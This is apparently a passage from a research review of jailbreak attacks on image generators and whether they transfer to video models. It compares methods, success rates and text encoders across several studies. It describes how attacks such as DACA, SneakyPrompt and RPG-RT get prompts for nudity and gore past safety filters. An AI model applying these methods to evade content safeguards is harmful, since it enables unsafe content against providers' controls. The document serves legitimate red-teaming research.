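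*DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does not use the text encoder either. It scores prompts with an image classifier and tries to bring the classifier's output as close as possible to the label "inappropriate". For each token in the prompt, it keeps a probability of replacing the token and weights for 20 candidate synonyms, then samples prompts according to these numbers.

Without gradients, the program has to estimate how each number affects the score. It raises a number z by a tiny amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and generates an image each time:

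estimated slope = [ L(z + δ) − L(z − δ) ] / 2δ

L is the distance between the classifier's output and the label. With the published settings, one request can take up to 8 + 5 × (16 × 12 × 2 + 8) = 1,968 images. This assumes that each score uses one image and that each pair of images is used to estimate every slope at once. Estimating the slopes one by one would multiply the number of images needed. Dang and colleagues name the long query time as a drawback of their method.

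The estimates may also contribute little. The team sets δ at around 0.00001, which hardly changes the probabilities. Two prompts drawn under nearly identical probabilities will differ mostly by chance, and dividing by such a small δ magnifies that difference.

A comparison in the paper supports this doubt. DiffZOO-Lite skips the slope estimates and replaces tokens with random synonyms. It tries as many finished prompts as the full method, at most 48 under the same settings. Averaged over six versions of Stable Diffusion with concept removal, it succeeded on 50% of nudity prompts and 80% of violence prompts, compared with 58% and 93% for the full method. In a small test on models from Stability AI and OpenAI, with 20 prompts per concept, DiffZOO-Lite did better in three of four comparisons. Much of DiffZOO's success therefore seems to come from trying many variants and checking each with the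 classifier.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PLA* that most earlier black-box attacks replace individual words, and that this leaves too small a space to search.

### Restating the request

The prompts from these searches often look like gibberish. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compares its method with SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and DACA on six image models, using 100 prompts. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion had low success rates, and their prompts had high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Mirage* (2026) makes the same point about MMA-Diffusion's prompts. A provider could use this trait to detect the attacks, and Yang, Hui and colleagues themselves suggest blocking words that appear in no dictionary.

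DACA (Divide-and-Conquer Attack) uses language models to write the prompt in ordinary sentences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes two steps. One language model breaks the forbidden scene into elements and describes them separately, avoiding words associated with the forbidden idea. Another combines the descriptions into a single polished prompt. The attacker needs a capable language model but no encoder. As the survey describes it, DACA optimizes no numerical score and uses no images while writing the prompt.

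*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023), which introduced the method, reports average bypass rates of 74.8% on DALL·E 3 and 64.0% on Midjourney V6 when GPT-4 wrote the prompts. Bypass rates do not measure whether the pictures matched the requests. Erotic content had the lowest rate on both image generators, at 44% and 40%. The average on DALL·E 3 varied widely with the model that wrote the prompts, from 46.8% for Qwen-14B to 76.6% for Qwen-Max, both from Alibaba.

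RPG-RT, from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), adds feedback to this approach. An attacker model rewrites prompts, the target responds, and a set of rules scores the responses. In the balloon example, the rules might rank a picture of a balloon above a picture of a kite, and the kite above a blocked prompt. RPG-RT turns these scores into preferences between prompts and fine-tunes the attacker model on them in each round.

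This requires a language model that the attacker can retrain, but no access to the target's internals. Each round of feedback requires queries to the image generator. The attacker may offset some of these queries later, because a trained model can write prompts for many requests, whereas SneakyPrompt starts a new search for each one.

### What has to carry over to another model

The six methods depend on different things, and these dependencies matter most when someone submits a finished prompt to a new target.

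| Method | Access needed | What it scores | Image queries per request | Tuned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder | Distance from a shifted vector | None during the search | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| MMA-Diffusion | A text encoder with gradients | Cosine with the request's vector | None during the search, 10 on hosted services | Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and a word list |
| SneakyPrompt | The target's responses and a copy of CLIP | Similarity to the request, with a penalty for blocks | 2 to 24 on average, at most 60 | The filter under attack |
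| DiffZOO | The target's images and an image classifier | The classifier's output | Up to about 2,000, from its settings | The model and safeguard under attack |
| DACA | A language model | No numerical score | None while writing | No particular encoder |
| RPG-RT | The target's responses and a trainable language model | Responses, by rules | Some in every training round | The target under attack |

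Prompts from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion need the target model's text encoder to be similar to the one they were optimized on. In the two-number example, suppose another model's encoder gives token D the vector (2, 0) instead of (2, 3) and agrees on everything else. The winning prompt AD is then at (4, 1), and its squared distance from the target is 16, only slightly better than the starting prompt's 17.

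Different text encoders may be similar enough for jailbreak prompts to transfer between them. Yang, Gao and colleagues tested their Stable Diffusion prompts unchanged on SDXL, a later model with different text encoders. The success rate fell only from 83% to 74% with four images per prompt, but from 68% to 45% with one. The researchers infer that encoders trained on similar data arrange meanings in similar ways. All of this evidence comes from image models. Dang and colleagues point out that any attack built on CLIP becomes a transfer attack if the target uses another kind of encoder.

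SneakyPrompt's final prompts also depend on the filter. Their average scores on the learned classifiers for sexual and violent content were between 0.41 and 0.48, and anything above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Because the search stopped just below that threshold, a slightly different filter could block many of the same prompts.

MMA-Diffusion's separate attack on output filters, which alters an uploaded image, got past the filter it was tuned on 89% of the time, but two other filters only 31% and 20% of the time. When Dang and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt against concept removal, where there was no filter to learn from, it produced nudity on 17% of prompts, compared with 21% for the unaltered prompts. An attacker can rerun the search on a new target, but then has to repeat the queries, each of which requires generating a clip on a video system.

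DACA's prompts don't require the new model to have a similar encoder or filter, but the model must interpret the description in much the same way and accept the whole prompt. Some DACA prompts exceeded 1,000 tokens, while Tencent's Hunyuan image model accepted 256 and the CLIP encoder used for Ring-A-Bell accepts 77. The generator must also combine the separate elements into the forbidden scene while the filter fails to do so, which is harder when the filter is itself a capable language model.

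## Do shared text encoders carry attacks from image to video models?

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use a text encoder to search for prompts, without generating images. If a video model used the same encoder, their prompts would produce the same vectors and perhaps the same content. However, most current video models use other encoders. Experiments on four models also suggest that moving a prompt's vectors has little effect on the video, even when the attacker has the encoder the model uses.

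### What the generator receives

The encoder splits a prompt into tokens and produces a vector for each one. *Wan* (2025), the technical report for Alibaba's video model of the same name, says the model uses a sequence of 512 such vectors. The generator uses them through cross-attention, which assigns every token a weight for each small region of the unfinished video and adds the weighted mix of token vectors to that region. For a red balloon over a park, "balloon" might get the most weight in regions of sky and "park" in regions near the ground. *3MDiT* (2025) notes that the text vectors stay fixed in this design, so every layer uses the same ones.

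The smaller version of Wan 2.1 has 30 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it calculates 360 maps of each token's influence at every denoising step, as *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) points out. A typical run has about 50 steps, which makes 18,000 maps for the word "balloon" alone. The encoder's output is only the start of this process, so it is hard to tell from that output what will appear on screen.

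Developers usually take a ready-made text encoder and keep it frozen while they train the generator, which saves computation and memory, according to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025). Freezing also makes it plausible that attacks transfer, because two developers who use the same frozen encoder in the same way get identical vectors from identical text, no matter how much their generators differ.

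### CLIP, T5 and language models

CLIP learned from images paired with captions. *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation* (2025) gives its training loss as

L = −log [ exp(h_I · h_T / τ) / Σ_j exp(h_I · h_T(j) / τ) ]

h_I is an image's vector, h_T is the vector of its own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in a batch, and τ is a scaling constant. Suppose a photograph of a balloon scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the only other caption in the batch, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73, and training pushes it toward 1. Captions of similar pictures end up with similar vectors, so attacks on image generators can use distances between CLIP vectors as a rough guide to what image a prompt will produce.

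T5 was trained only on text. Its encoder processes an input text, and a decoder uses the result to predict a target text one token at a time. Language-model encoders were trained mainly to predict the next token, and the multimodal ones were also trained on images. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL started with a text-only language model and then trained it together with a vision encoder on questions about images.

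The encoders also differ in how tokens influence one another. In T5, each token's vector depends on the whole prompt. Language models use causal attention, so each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. A few characters at the end of a prompt can therefore change every T5 vector, but not the earlier vectors from a language model. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's report on its video model, describes T5's two-way attention as better for guiding a generator, so the developers added a small "token refiner" that passes information in both directions.

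The models that matter for this question use the following encoders:

| Model | Output | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Images | CLIP |
| DALL·E 2 | Images | CLIP |
| ModelScope | Video | CLIP |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | Video | T5 |
| CogVideoX | Video | T5 |
| Wan 2.1 | Video | umT5, a multilingual relative of T5 |
| HunyuanVideo (2024) | Video | A multimodal language model, plus CLIP-Large |
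| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (2025) | Video | Qwen2.5-VL, plus Glyph-ByT5 |

Most of the image attacks were developed on Stable Diffusion or on CLIP itself, and ModelScope is the only video model here that relies on CLIP alone. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write in *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* that the model evolved from Stable Diffusion, so the two may well share an encoder. But CLIP exists in several versions that produce different vectors, so two models that both use CLIP may still have different encoders.

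Developers of newer models have moved away from CLIP but haven't settled on one replacement. Wan's developers found that umT5 gave a lower training loss than the language models Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. A multimodal model, Qwen-VL, did about as well as umT5 (42.91 against 43.01 on FID, an image quality measure where lower is better) but was larger. Tencent preferred a multimodal language model for HunyuanVideo, arguing that it matches text to images better than T5 does and handles detail better than CLIP. According to *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the current version also has a second encoder, Glyph-ByT5, which helps the model draw legible writing.

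### The transfer hypothesis and its weak points

The shared-encoder hypothesis is that a prompt which moves the vectors in a shared encoder should have the same effect in both models. It combines two claims:

1. The same prompt produces the same vectors in the image model and the video model.
2. The same vectors lead both generators to draw the same content.

If a disguised prompt produced exactly the same vectors as the original request, the video generator would receive the same input from both, so the disguised prompt would work as well as the direct one while avoiding some input filters. In practice, attacks only get close to the intended vectors. Each generator learned how to respond to those vectors from its own data, so a difference that doesn't matter in an image model may matter in a video model.

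The first claim is less likely to hold when the tokenizers differ. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabularies of 49,408 tokens for CLIP, 32,000 for T5 and 128,000 for a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3. One encoder might treat "balloon" as a single token while another splits it into "ball" and "oon". Ordinary words can keep their effect despite this because each encoder learned what they mean, but a nonsense string that a search assembled from CLIP's fragments has no such meaning, and T5 will split it in other places.

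Using several encoders at once is another obstacle to transfer. HunyuanVideo (2024) uses a single CLIP vector as general guidance for the whole video and gets the detailed description from a language model. A prompt tuned on CLIP might produce the intended CLIP vector while the language model's vectors represent something else or nothing recognizable.

Two video models built on the same language model can still get different vectors from the same prompt. HunyuanVideo places instructions before the user's text, and with causal attention those instructions influence every vector that follows. Developers also choose which layer to take the vectors from. *EasyAnimate* (2024) describes a model that takes them from the second-to-last layer of Qwen2-VL, then normalizes them and passes them through another trained layer.

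Finally, a system may rewrite the prompt before encoding it. The attacker optimized the encoding of the original prompt, but the generator receives the encoding of the rewritten one. Wan's developers use the language model Qwen2.5-Plus to add detail and natural motion to prompts and to match the structure of the training captions. They instruct it to keep the original meaning. A nonsense string has no clear meaning to keep, so the rewriter will probably drop it or replace it with a real word, although Wan's report includes no test of this.

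### An image attack on four video models

T2VAttack offers the most direct evidence on the second claim, although it isn't a jailbreak study. Li and colleagues used harmless prompts and tried to make the videos match the text less well or show less motion. One method they tested was QueryFreeAdv, an attack on Stable Diffusion that adds five characters to a prompt. It chooses the characters that move the prompt's vector furthest from its starting point, without generating any images during the search.

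The researchers reran this attack on each video model's own encoder instead of transferring finished prompts. The attacker therefore had the exact vectors for each model, so differences between encoders could not explain a failure.

They compared it with two of their own methods, which use feedback from the video. T2VAttack-S finds the words that matter most to the score and replaces up to three of them with synonyms. T2VAttack-I tries 64 words at the start of the prompt, generates a clip for each, and keeps the word that damages the clip most. All clips lasted two seconds.

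Li and colleagues measured how well videos matched text using ViCLIP, a model trained to compare videos with descriptions. They divided its cosine similarity by 0.364 to get a score, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. ModelScope's starting score of 81.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.30.

| Model | Encoder | Original score | Drop, QueryFreeAdv | Drop, T2VAttack-S | Drop, T2VAttack-I |
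|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | Language model | 83.0 | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 |

The QueryFreeAdv column shows the best of three search procedures, and even these drops may be partly due to chance. The team selected prompts whose videos had scored especially well, so scores would normally fall somewhat on a new run. The image attack also did little to reduce motion. At best, it lowered the motion score by 5.4 points on ModelScope and 6.7 on CogVideoX, while Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo produced slightly more motion than before. T2VAttack-I lowered motion by 29.9 to 62.9 points.

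For ModelScope, Li and colleagues also checked whether the prompts whose vectors moved furthest had the videos that degraded most. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Attack | Average movement of the vector | Average drop | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueryFreeAdv, greedy search | 0.23 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| QueryFreeAdv, genetic search | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
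| QueryFreeAdv, gradient search | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| T2VAttack-I | 0.21 | 25.1 | – |

The genetic search moved the vectors furthest but did less damage than the greedy search. T2VAttack-I moved them slightly less but did at least seven times as much damage as either search.

One likely reason is that distance does not measure the direction of a change. Suppose a prompt has the vector (3, 3), and a generator draws a balloon whenever the first number is above 2 and ignores the second. Changing the vector to (1, 3) removes the balloon, while changing it to (3, 1) has no effect. Both changes reduce the cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0.89, so an attack that scores only distance would rate them equally and might select the one that has no effect.

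The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. All the p-values were above 0.4, which for a ρ of 0.08 implies a sample of not much more than 100 prompts, so a true correlation of around 0.2 remains possible. Each search also moved every vector as far as it could, which may have left too little variation to reveal a relation. The result covers only ModelScope, so we can't assume the same for T5 or language-model encoders, though the small drops on the other three models suggest the same.

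The gap between 3.3 and 25.1 points also reflects the number of candidate words tried, not only the difference between the two scores. T2VAttack-I tried 64 candidates. On ModelScope, the drop was 11.9 points with 8 candidates, 16.7 with 16 and 20.3 with 32. Position explains less of the gap, because adding a word at the end of the prompt still lowered the score by 20.0 points. Deleting a random word lowered it by 7.3 points, more than twice as much as the best QueryFreeAdv search, although a deletion also removes something that the score measures.

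### What this implies for jailbreaks

An encoder's score doesn't reliably predict the video, so an attacker who searches with the encoder alone still has to generate clips to find out which prompts work. This makes the approach much less appealing, because generating clips takes most of the compute. The results also favour methods that use the video model's responses during the search.

But T2VAttack does not show that encoder-based jailbreaks must fail. QueryFreeAdv pushes a vector away from its starting point in any direction, while Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion try to move it close to a particular target. In the two-number example, a prompt that lands near (3, 3) will probably produce a balloon, even if the distance it moved does not predict the result. To test jailbreaks properly, researchers would need to measure how close each prompt comes to its target vector and check whether the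 video shows the requested content.

T2VAttack also doesn't show whether video models are harder to attack this way than image models. To find out, researchers would have to run the same altered prompts on an image generator with the same encoder and score both outputs in a comparable way. Because the prompts were harmless, the study provides no evidence about filters.

The few relevant jailbreak results suggest that encoder-based attacks work poorly on video models. Ying and colleagues measured a success rate of only 8% for Ring-A-Bell on Wan, which does not use CLIP to read its prompts. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) applied Ring-A-Bell to prompts in two categories of unsafe content for three open models that animate a starting image. Unsafety scores assigned by GPT-4o fell in five of the six comparisons, including a drop from 70.8 to 40.5 on CogVideoX. Scores for how well the videos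 followed the text also fell in five of six, which suggests that the altered prompts had lost some of their meaning. The starting image supplies part of the content in these models, so the results may not apply to video generated from text alone.

### Does rewriting remove the odd words?

Li and colleagues credit HunyuanVideo's prompt rewriting with neutralizing T2VAttack-I, but their results don't support such a strong claim. Adding a single word still lowered HunyuanVideo's scores by 21.4 points for matching the text and 29.9 for motion. These were the smallest drops among the four models, but HunyuanVideo also had the smallest drops under T2VAttack-S, which replaces words with synonyms, a change that prompt rewriting is unlikely to undo. HunyuanVideo may therefore be harder to disrupt in general, and only a test with and without rewriting could distinguish between the two explanations.

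Rewriting should hurt an encoder-only attack more than one that searches with video feedback. If a rewriter removes an added word seven times out of eight, an attacker who submits a single optimized prompt will usually lose that word. A search with 64 candidates would still have about eight that survive, and on ModelScope, eight candidates were enough for a drop of 11.9 points. The search requires no information about the rewriter because it selects candidates by how much they damage the final video.

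Rewriting does less to weaken jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, because a rewriter that keeps the meaning of a sentence also keeps any unsafe scene the sentence describes indirectly. Rewriting is therefore a poor substitute for a filter, unless developers also instruct the rewriter to remove unsafe content.

### Transfer without a shared encoder

Prompts can transfer well between models with different encoders. In *TEAR*, He, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ordinary-sounding prompts that lead to unsafe videos, and a second model revised them using feedback from the target. The researchers then submitted prompts made for one video model to four others. Success rates across the 20 pairs ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, averaging 76.4%.

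Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo are the most informative pair. Wan 2.2 likely kept its predecessor's umT5 encoder, in which case the two models share no encoder. Yet success rates were only about five to seven percentage points lower when prompts made for one model were used on the other. On HunyuanVideo, prompts made for Wan succeeded 75.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for prompts made for HunyuanVideo itself. On Wan, prompts made for HunyuanVideo succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for prompts made for Wan itself.

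These prompts probably transfer because both encoders understand ordinary English and both generators have learned to draw what it describes. Neither open model has a filter, so this is enough for the prompts to work. The other three models, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2, are commercial services whose encoders are not public, so we can't tell from their results whether sharing an encoder helps.

Attacks can therefore transfer without a shared encoder, at least when the prompts are in natural language. A shared encoder could still help garbled prompts transfer, because they depend on one encoder's peculiarities. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of jailbreak transfer between video models with the same T5 or language-model encoder. CogVideoX and Open-Sora 1.2 would be a practical pair to test because both are open and use T5. Researchers could optimize prompts on CogVideoX's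 encoder and submit them unchanged to Open-Sora and to HunyuanVideo, which uses a different encoder, with direct prompts as a baseline on each. If the encoder carries the attack, the prompts should lose much less of their effect on Open-Sora than on HunyuanVideo.

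## How often do attacks built for image generators work on video generators?

In most published tests, Ring-A-Bell and DACA produce fewer unsafe videos than the benchmark prompts they are supposed to improve on. RPG-RT produces more than those prompts, but with many more attempts. Nearly all of these tests come from papers that introduce a new video attack and compare it with older methods. The researchers had little reason to make the image attacks work as well as possible, so their results show what such attacks achieve with modest effort.

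The papers also don't report checking that a prompt worked on an image generator before submitting it to a video model. An attacker who kept only the prompts that had already produced the intended image might succeed more often.

### Success rates and what the baselines contain

The table gives average success rates across all the categories each team used. The teams tried each baseline prompt once. They appear to have done the same with Ring-A-Bell and DACA prompts, except in the test by Fang and colleagues.

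| Target | Source | Judge | Tries for the attack | Baseline | Ring-A-Bell | DACA | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | | | | | | | |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 42% | 8% | 30% | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 47% | 27% | 35% | – |
| HunyuanVideo, version unclear | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 49% | 24% | 36% | – |
| **Filter added by the researchers** | | | | | | | |
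| Open-Sora 1.1 | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 55.7% | – | 22.3% | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | Fang and colleagues | Not named | Up to 10 | – | – | 72.9% | – |
| **Hosted** | | | | | | | |
| Pixverse V5 | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 28% | 15% | 29% | – |
| Hailuo 02 | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 33% | 28% | 31% | – |
| Kling 2.1 Master | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 35% | 24% | 33% | – |
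| Seedance 1.0 Pro | Ying and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 34% | 15% | 27% | – |
| Pika 1.5 | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 47.7% | – | 14.6% | – |
| Luma 1.0 | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 32.9% | – | 10.3% | – |
| Kling 1.0 | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 29.3% | – | 7.3% | – |
| Veo 3.1 | Peng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1 | 39.2% | – | 20.7% | – |
| Sora 2 | Peng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1 | 32.7% | – | 16.7% | – |
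| Seedance, apparently 1.5 Pro | Peng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1 | 36.1% | – | 18.4% | – |
| Kling v1 | Peng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1 | 35.3% | – | 18.1% | – |
| Veo 2 | Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 15 | 33.1% | – | – | 61.8% |
| Kling v1.0 | Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 15 | 37.2% | – | – | 57.7% |
| Hailuo T2V-01-Director | Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 15 | 40.9% | – | – | 55.9% |
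| Luma Ray2 | Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 15 | 39.5% | – | – | 52.3% |
| Sora 2 | Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 15 | 30.5% | – | – | 34.1% |

Only Ying and colleagues compare the attacks with plain requests, because they tried to remove benchmark prompts that earlier attacks had already altered. The other teams sampled the benchmark at random and do not mention removing such prompts, so their baselines may include some of the prompts from attacks on image generators, which make up about 15% of the full benchmark.

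This mixture could raise the baseline above the rate for plain requests, but it can't explain why DACA does worse. If 15% of the prompts that Peng and colleagues used on Veo 3.1 were already altered, and all of them worked, the success rate for the plain requests would be 28.5%. If DACA had also failed on every altered prompt, its rate on the plain ones would be 24.4%, which is still lower. By the same calculation, DACA does worse on the other seven targets that Peng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested.

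### Open models

A model without a filter will accept a plain request, so rewriting the request can only change how well it describes the scene. On all three open models that Ying and colleagues tested, DACA did 12 to 13 points worse than direct prompts, and Ring-A-Bell did 20 to 35 points worse.

The attacks reduced success rates most in the categories where direct prompts worked best. Direct prompts for pornography and gore succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three models. DACA's prompts succeeded 28% to 36% of the time for pornography and 54% to 72% for gore, while Ring-A-Bell's succeeded 34% to 54% of the time for pornography and 8% to 38% for gore. The models had no filter to evade, and the rewriting obscured the requested content, so the generators produced it less often.

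DACA did beat direct prompts on every open model in four of the 14 categories: disturbing content, public figures, political sensitivity and copyright. The biggest gain was on CogVideoX, where disturbing videos rose from 24% to 50%. Politically sensitive videos on Wan rose almost as much, from 28% to 52%. DACA may have helped because it describes a scene piece by piece, which could help a model that doesn't recognize a name or an event. With 50 prompts per category, some of the smaller gains could be chance. Agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence if they all received the same DACA prompts.

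Ring-A-Bell's results give little support to the idea that a shared encoder helps an attack transfer. The 2024 HunyuanVideo uses a CLIP encoder alongside its language model, while CogVideoX uses only T5. If CLIP helped, Ring-A-Bell should have kept more of the direct success rate on HunyuanVideo, but it kept about half there and nearly 60% on CogVideoX. This is a weak test because it is unclear which HunyuanVideo version Ying and colleagues ran.

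### Hosted systems

Filters should make these attacks more useful, because direct prompts can now fail before anyone sees a video. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, DACA almost caught up with direct prompts, trailing by about two points on Hailuo and Kling and by six on Seedance, and leading by two videos out of 700 on Pixverse. With samples of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points, so DACA and direct prompts were effectively tied on every system except Seedance. Ring-A-Bell still trailed direct prompts on all four systems, by 5 to 19 points.

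On Kling 2.1 Master, rewriting prompts helped only where direct prompts usually failed. Direct prompts for gore succeeded 92% of the time, almost as often as on the open models, so Kling's filters evidently let most gore through. Rewriting lowered the success rate to 52% with DACA and 42% with Ring-A-Bell. Direct prompts for pornography succeeded only 22% of the time, probably because the filters stopped most of the videos. DACA raised that rate to 34% and Ring-A-Bell raised it to 42%.

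On the open models, direct prompts for pornography produced the content almost every time when nothing blocked them, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts did so between a third and a half of the time. If a hosted model generates the content at similar rates, Ring-A-Bell's prompts and videos have to get through its filters roughly two to three times as often as direct ones for the attack to succeed as often.

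Rewriting prompts with an image attack doesn't always help against strict filtering. On Pixverse, direct prompts for gore succeeded only 24% of the time, but DACA and Ring-A-Bell succeeded even less often, at 14% and 12%. Both attacks beat direct prompts when Ying and colleagues put a GPT-4 filter in front of Hailuo and ran 210 of the prompts again, though they still failed at least 90% of the time. DACA succeeded 10% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 5.5%, compared with 3% for direct prompts.

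Peng and colleagues report a much larger loss for DACA, which reached only about half the baseline rate on Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling v1. Liu and colleagues also found a loss, but the exact numbers from Peng and colleagues need confirmation. In 45 of their 56 comparisons (14 categories on four systems), DACA's rate is within two percentage points, or one video out of 50, of exactly half the baseline. If each baseline success had an independent, even chance of surviving DACA's rewriting, only about 27 comparisons would be that close.

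The Veo 3.1 baseline also has a problem. It includes success rates of 5%, 41% and 55%, which are impossible with 50 prompts and one video each. The team may have used more prompts or videos for that baseline than for DACA.

The Sora 2 results also need a small caution, because the paper cites a report on Open-Sora 2.0, an open model, for Sora 2. This is probably a citation error, since the text describes a commercial system with built-in filters. Only 4% of the baseline prompts for pornography worked, which also fits a heavily filtered service. Lee and colleagues found 0% on Sora 2 in the same category.

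### Blocked prompts, lost meaning and poor prompt-following

Ying and colleagues blame DACA's failures on filters, arguing that it swaps sensitive words for transparent euphemisms, so a good filter still recognizes the request. That may be true of a filter that uses a strong language model such as GPT-4, but DACA also lost 12 points on Wan, which had no filter. They suggest that Ring-A-Bell's prompts drift from the original meaning, which fits the results on open models better.

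In Fang and colleagues' breakdown of failures, most of DACA's queries passed the check and then produced a safe video, which also suggests that filters were not the main reason the attack failed. A stricter filter would have blocked some of those prompts earlier, but they would have failed either way.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DACA's videos had the lowest average similarity to the request on all four target models, at 0.240 to 0.247, compared with 0.251 to 0.259 for the benchmark prompts. Those averages count blocked attempts as black videos, so the lower scores could come from blocking, from videos that strayed from the request, or from both.

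Prompt length may contribute too. DACA's longest prompts for image models were well over Wan's limit of 512 tokens. If the video tests used prompts that long, Wan would have cut off the end of the description, possibly including details needed to put the scene together.

Image attacks are also designed to describe a single picture, so they can leave out the order of events. This seems to make them less effective in the sequential action category, where the harm lies in that order. On all eight hosted systems that Ying and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested, DACA fell further below the baseline in this category than it did on average. On Veo 3.1, for example, success fell from 58% to 20%, compared with an average fall from 39.2% to 20.7%. Even RPG-RT, which beat the baseline overall on all five of its targets, did worse than the baseline in this category on Veo 2, Kling and Sora 2.

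The best evidence on prompt-following comes from Ma and colleagues, who weren't promoting a rival attack. They tested Ring-A-Bell and a simple translation of the prompts into Chinese on the same three open models that animate a starting image. They avoided more elaborate attacks because they expected these models to follow complicated instructions poorly. The tests covered self-harm and misinformation, giving 12 comparisons with the original prompts.

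The unsafety and text-match scores both fell in ten comparisons and both rose in the other two, so the attacks produced less harm when the model followed the text less well. But Ma and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the videos with the original or the altered text. If they used the altered text, a garbled or Chinese prompt could have lowered the match score even when the video was no worse.

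Translating the prompts into Chinese weakened the attack most on CogVideoX, where the unsafety score for misinformation fell from 30.6 to 1.3. A text encoder trained mainly on English would capture little of a Chinese prompt's meaning, so the model may have failed to interpret the request.

Both attacks did get past a text filter more often. LLaMA-Guard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 35% of the original self-harm prompts, 13% of the Ring-A-Bell versions and 9% of the translations. Ma and colleagues measured this separately from the videos, but the two results can be combined into a rough estimate of how the attacks would do with the filter in place:

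estimated score = unsafety score × (1 − share of prompts caught)

For the original prompts on CogVideoX, this is 70.8 × 0.65, or 46.0.

| Model | Original, no filter | Ring-A-Bell, no filter | Translation, no filter | Original, with filter | Ring-A-Bell, with filter | Translation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL | 37.2 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| CogVideoX | 70.8 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 29.1 |
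| Open-Sora-Plan | 36.4 | 34.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 |

The numbers are average unsafety scores from 0 to 100, so they can't be compared with success rates. With the filter, both attacks overtake the original prompts on I2VGen-XL and Open-Sora-Plan but not on CogVideoX, where the attacks had lost too much of the content. The estimate assumes that the prompts the filter caught would have produced videos of average harmfulness. If the filter catches the most harmful prompts, the original prompts would score lower than shown, and the attacks would compare more favourably.

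In the misinformation category, by contrast, LLaMA-Guard caught none of the original prompts, so the attacks had nothing to evade, and they lowered the unsafety score in five of six comparisons.

### Why DACA's results differ so much

DACA's success rate on Kling differs widely between studies. Liu and colleagues found 7.3% on Kling 1.0, Peng and colleagues found 18.1% on Kling v1, and Ying and colleagues found 33% on Kling 2.1 Master. The baselines in these studies vary much less, at 29.3%, 35.3% and 35% respectively. A more lenient judge or a better video model would normally raise both DACA's rate and the baseline, so neither easily explains why only DACA's rate varied so much.

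A change in Kling's filters is also an unlikely explanation. If Kling dropped its prompt filter between the two versions, direct requests should have gained more than disguised ones, but the gap between them nearly disappeared on the newer version.

The ratio between DACA's rate and the baseline depends more on the paper than on the target.

| Source | Targets | DACA's rate as a share of the baseline |
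|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pika, Luma, Kling, Open-Sora | 25% to 40% |
| Peng and colleagues | Veo, Sora, Seedance, Kling | 51% to 53% |
| Ying and colleagues | Wan, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo | 71% to 75% |
| Ying and colleagues | Pixverse, Hailuo, Kling, Seedance | 81% to 101% |

This suggests that much of the spread comes from how each team ran the attack. DACA depends heavily on the language model that writes its prompts, as its results on the image generator DALL·E 3 showed. Liu and colleagues say only that they used the default settings, and Peng and colleagues say only that they followed the original implementation as closely as possible. The choice of requests could add to the difference, since DACA may have trouble rewriting prompts that another attack has already turned into nonsense, which would affect the random samples more than the cleaned one.

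Newer video models may also follow DACA's long descriptions better, which would make the attack more effective on Kling 2.1 Master. To separate these explanations, someone would have to submit the same DACA prompts to several versions of one model.

The 72.9% success rate that Fang and colleagues report on CogVideoX-5B has a simpler explanation. DACA had up to ten queries per request, each with a different prompt. An attack that succeeds on 12% of independent tries has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ying and colleagues measured a 35% success rate on the same model, apparently with a single try.

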